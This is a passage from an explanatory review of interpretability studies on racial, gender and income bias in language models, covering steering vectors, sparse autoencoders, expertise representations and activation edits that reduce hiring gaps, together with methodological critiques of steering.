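In Llama-3.1-8B, steering didn't reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted letters fell below 50%, which suggests that the model could no longer answer coherently. The experiment forces a choice between the two letters, so even a badly disrupted model appears to make a decision unless this probability is checked.

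Tripathy and Buckmann also ran placebo tests, in which both names in a pair came from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals, so replacing one name with another is not enough to produce the effect. But a shorter vector makes a smaller intervention at the same $\alpha$, and Tripathy and Buckmann don't mention rescaling the placebo vectors to match the originals. Comparing vectors of equal length would give better evidence that race, and not just the size of the intervention, made the difference.

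They then tried to trace the difference to specific features using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning. At four layers, they looked for the features that varied most with the race associated with the name, after allowing for credit score and the other details. None had an obvious connection to race. The information may be spread over many features, or the dictionary of about 16,000 features may be too small to include the right one. An auditor who relied on these features alone would have missed a difference that steering could use.

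In separate adversarial tests, they found that people with control over the model's instructions or training could make its decisions unequal.

### Inferred competence

The mortgage study looked for a difference between groups and then tested its effect on decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) started instead with competence, a quality that should affect decisions, and tested whether a person's group changes how the model represents it.

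They wrote sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others typical of beginners. Subtracting the average activation for beginners from the average for experts gives an expertise vector $e$. The expertise score of a new text is the position of its last token's activation $h$ along this vector:

$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B each answered 100 questions from each of 20 occupations. A remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", followed each question. The researchers compared the expertise scores with the reading level of the answers, which they estimated from word length, sentence length and the share of difficult words.

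In steering tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, adding the expertise vector made answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier. The expertise score was also higher for users in a relevant occupation, so it seems to measure something like competence. But it also varied with characteristics that should be irrelevant, and the pattern differed even between two models from the same family. Gemma-2-2B had higher scores for users who described themselves as White or Black than for Hispanic or Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

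Reading level hardly varied with race or gender, but it was higher for high-income users than for low-income ones. Adding a relevant occupation often reduced the differences in expertise scores, though in Gemma-2-9B it often increased them.

The second task used 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that indicated race and gender. Steering with the expertise vector changed the share of candidates the models would hire:

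| Model | Steered towards beginner | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. The main text presents this as another case where equal decisions hide unequal representations, but the appendix reports no significant group differences in expertise scores on this task either. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the average scores for the four combinations of race and gender were all between 67.0 and 67.3. The evidence for a hidden difference therefore comes from the question-answering task, not the hiring task.

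The Llama result also shows that the effects of steering alone can't explain a model's normal decisions. Adding the expertise vector made Llama-3-8B slightly more likely to hire candidates, and subtracting it made the model much less likely to hire them. But without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller found that the model relied more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork.

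### Hiring bias that appears with realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) adapted an earlier hiring task. They asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in the name and other signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, interview rates were nearly equal across groups.

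The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when given Meta's description and required to answer yes or no. Deleting the description's passages about diversity made little difference.

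The effects of small changes to the prompt were hard to predict. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The explanations never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios. For a direction $u$ of length 1, they changed each activation $v$ to

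$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $b$ is halfway between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If White-named candidates average 6 and Black-named candidates average 2, the edit moves every activation to 4 along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. They applied this edit to every token in every layer.

Removing the direction completely, as earlier work did to debias word embeddings, sets an activation's position along it to 0, which may be far from the model's normal values. In early tests, this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving activations to the midpoint worked much better, with gaps between groups typically falling below 1 percentage point and never exceeding 2.5.

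The researchers also tried removing the names and indicating race through membership of a college's alumni network. Candidates in the networks of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, did better than those in the networks of Georgetown or Emory. Editing the model with the directions calculated from the artificial scenarios greatly reduced this gap too, so the directions capture more than particular names.

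The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models. With realistic prompts, it also raised Gemma-3-12B's average acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. But closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower rate would account for only 6 of the 13.5 points, so the edit probably changed other aspects of the decisions as well.

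### Can a suppressed association return?

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that testing outputs is not enough, because a model that suppresses an association may stop suppressing it when its instructions, training or use changes. Fuentes and Mueller likewise recommend measuring representations alongside behaviour.

The hiring experiments are the best evidence for this worry. The same models treated the same résumés differently when the prompt described a real company, and neutralising the directions for race and gender removed most of the gap. The encoded information therefore contributed to the unequal decisions, and the researchers showed this without pushing activations far beyond either group's average.

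But an ordinary paired test revealed the gap once the prompts were realistic. This supports improving output tests as much as it supports looking inside the model. Karvonen and Marks also explored whether internal features could predict which models would become biased. They saw a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many possible ways to do the analysis. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent. An internal audit might give advance warning of such a bias, but these experiments don't establish that it can.

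The case for checking representations is simpler when an application uses them directly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models which process both images and text often encode a florist or nurse of unclear gender as female, but answer "male" when forced to choose. Search and ranking systems, including those built on BERT, can use a model's vectors without its final answer, so training that corrects only the answer wouldn't protect their users.

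### Is encoding a group a bias?

The opposing view is that a model can represent a group without being biased against it. For example, a probe that separates "he" from "she" is not evidence of a stereotype. On this view, the growing difference in the mortgage study is not by itself a bias, because the model approved both groups equally.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that representing race can even reduce measured bias. They gave Llama 3 models the words "black" and "white" and asked them to match each with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A model with no preference would link "black" with the negative word 50% of the time. The 70-billion-weight base model did so 64.1% of the time, and the version trained to be safe and helpful did so 91.4%. When asked directly whether it agreed with such associations, that version almost always rejected them.

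Tests on a smaller Llama 3 suggested an explanation. In the matching task, the safety-trained version represented "black" and "white" mostly as colours, so its training against racial stereotypes may not have applied. When the researchers replaced the activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", the share of biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Making race more prominent inside the model therefore made its answers less stereotyped, whereas an auditor who thought encoding race was the problem would expect them to become more stereotyped.

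This result is limited evidence of racial bias because the two words are ambiguous. If the model represents "black" as a colour, its association with guilt may reflect expressions about darkness. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, 38.5% of matches were biased, below the 50% expected without a preference.

The expertise scores are harder to dismiss than a record of someone's race, because a model's assessment of a person's capabilities could plausibly affect how it treats that person. Fuentes and Mueller define bias as the influence of an irrelevant attribute on this internal assessment, so a model can be biased under their definition even if no user ever gets a worse answer. A company that has to prove equal treatment and a researcher who wants to predict future failures may reasonably use different definitions.

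### Activations that no real text produces

A further objection applies to steering itself. Adding a large vector may create activations that no real text would produce, so the response may reveal little about how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a tiny network in which this happens. It has three hidden units and chooses class A if their total is above 0. The researchers added the average difference between classes A and B to both examples of class B:

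| Example | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both decisions to class A, as an auditor might have predicted. But the first decision changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every natural example. Someone who looked only at the decisions would wrongly conclude that steering had activated the network's normal route to class A.

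Grant and colleagues also found that common interventions on real language models, including average-difference vectors, moved activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't make every such result wrong. A shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, and whether it matters depends on the researcher's claim. Discrimination produced by unnatural activations still shows that someone with access to the activations could make a model discriminate, but it is much weaker evidence that the model tends to discriminate in normal use.

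This distinction matters for the mortgage results. The difference vector at layer 24 was about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by $\alpha = 40$ adds a vector about 40% as large as the original activation. If the two are roughly at right angles, the cosine similarity between the original and steered activations is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.93$. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared a Gemma 3 model's activations without steering, in a different task, and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 for 95% of pairs. Changing the name on a real application corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ on average, and it changed only 22 decisions in the 1,500 pairs.

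That study of confidence also shows how to make a steering test more convincing. Its interventions kept the similarity above 0.99 and changed the activations' length by no more than about 10%. As a control, the researchers disturbed a neighbouring token's activations by a similar amount. This had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption couldn't explain the result. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes another option, moving activations along the curved surface that natural activations occupy instead of in a straight line.

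A repeat of the mortgage test could use these safeguards, along with random and same-race vectors of equal length. If small, natural shifts towards Black names still lowered the model's confidence in approving an application, that would be good evidence of a bias that does not appear in the yes-or-no decisions.
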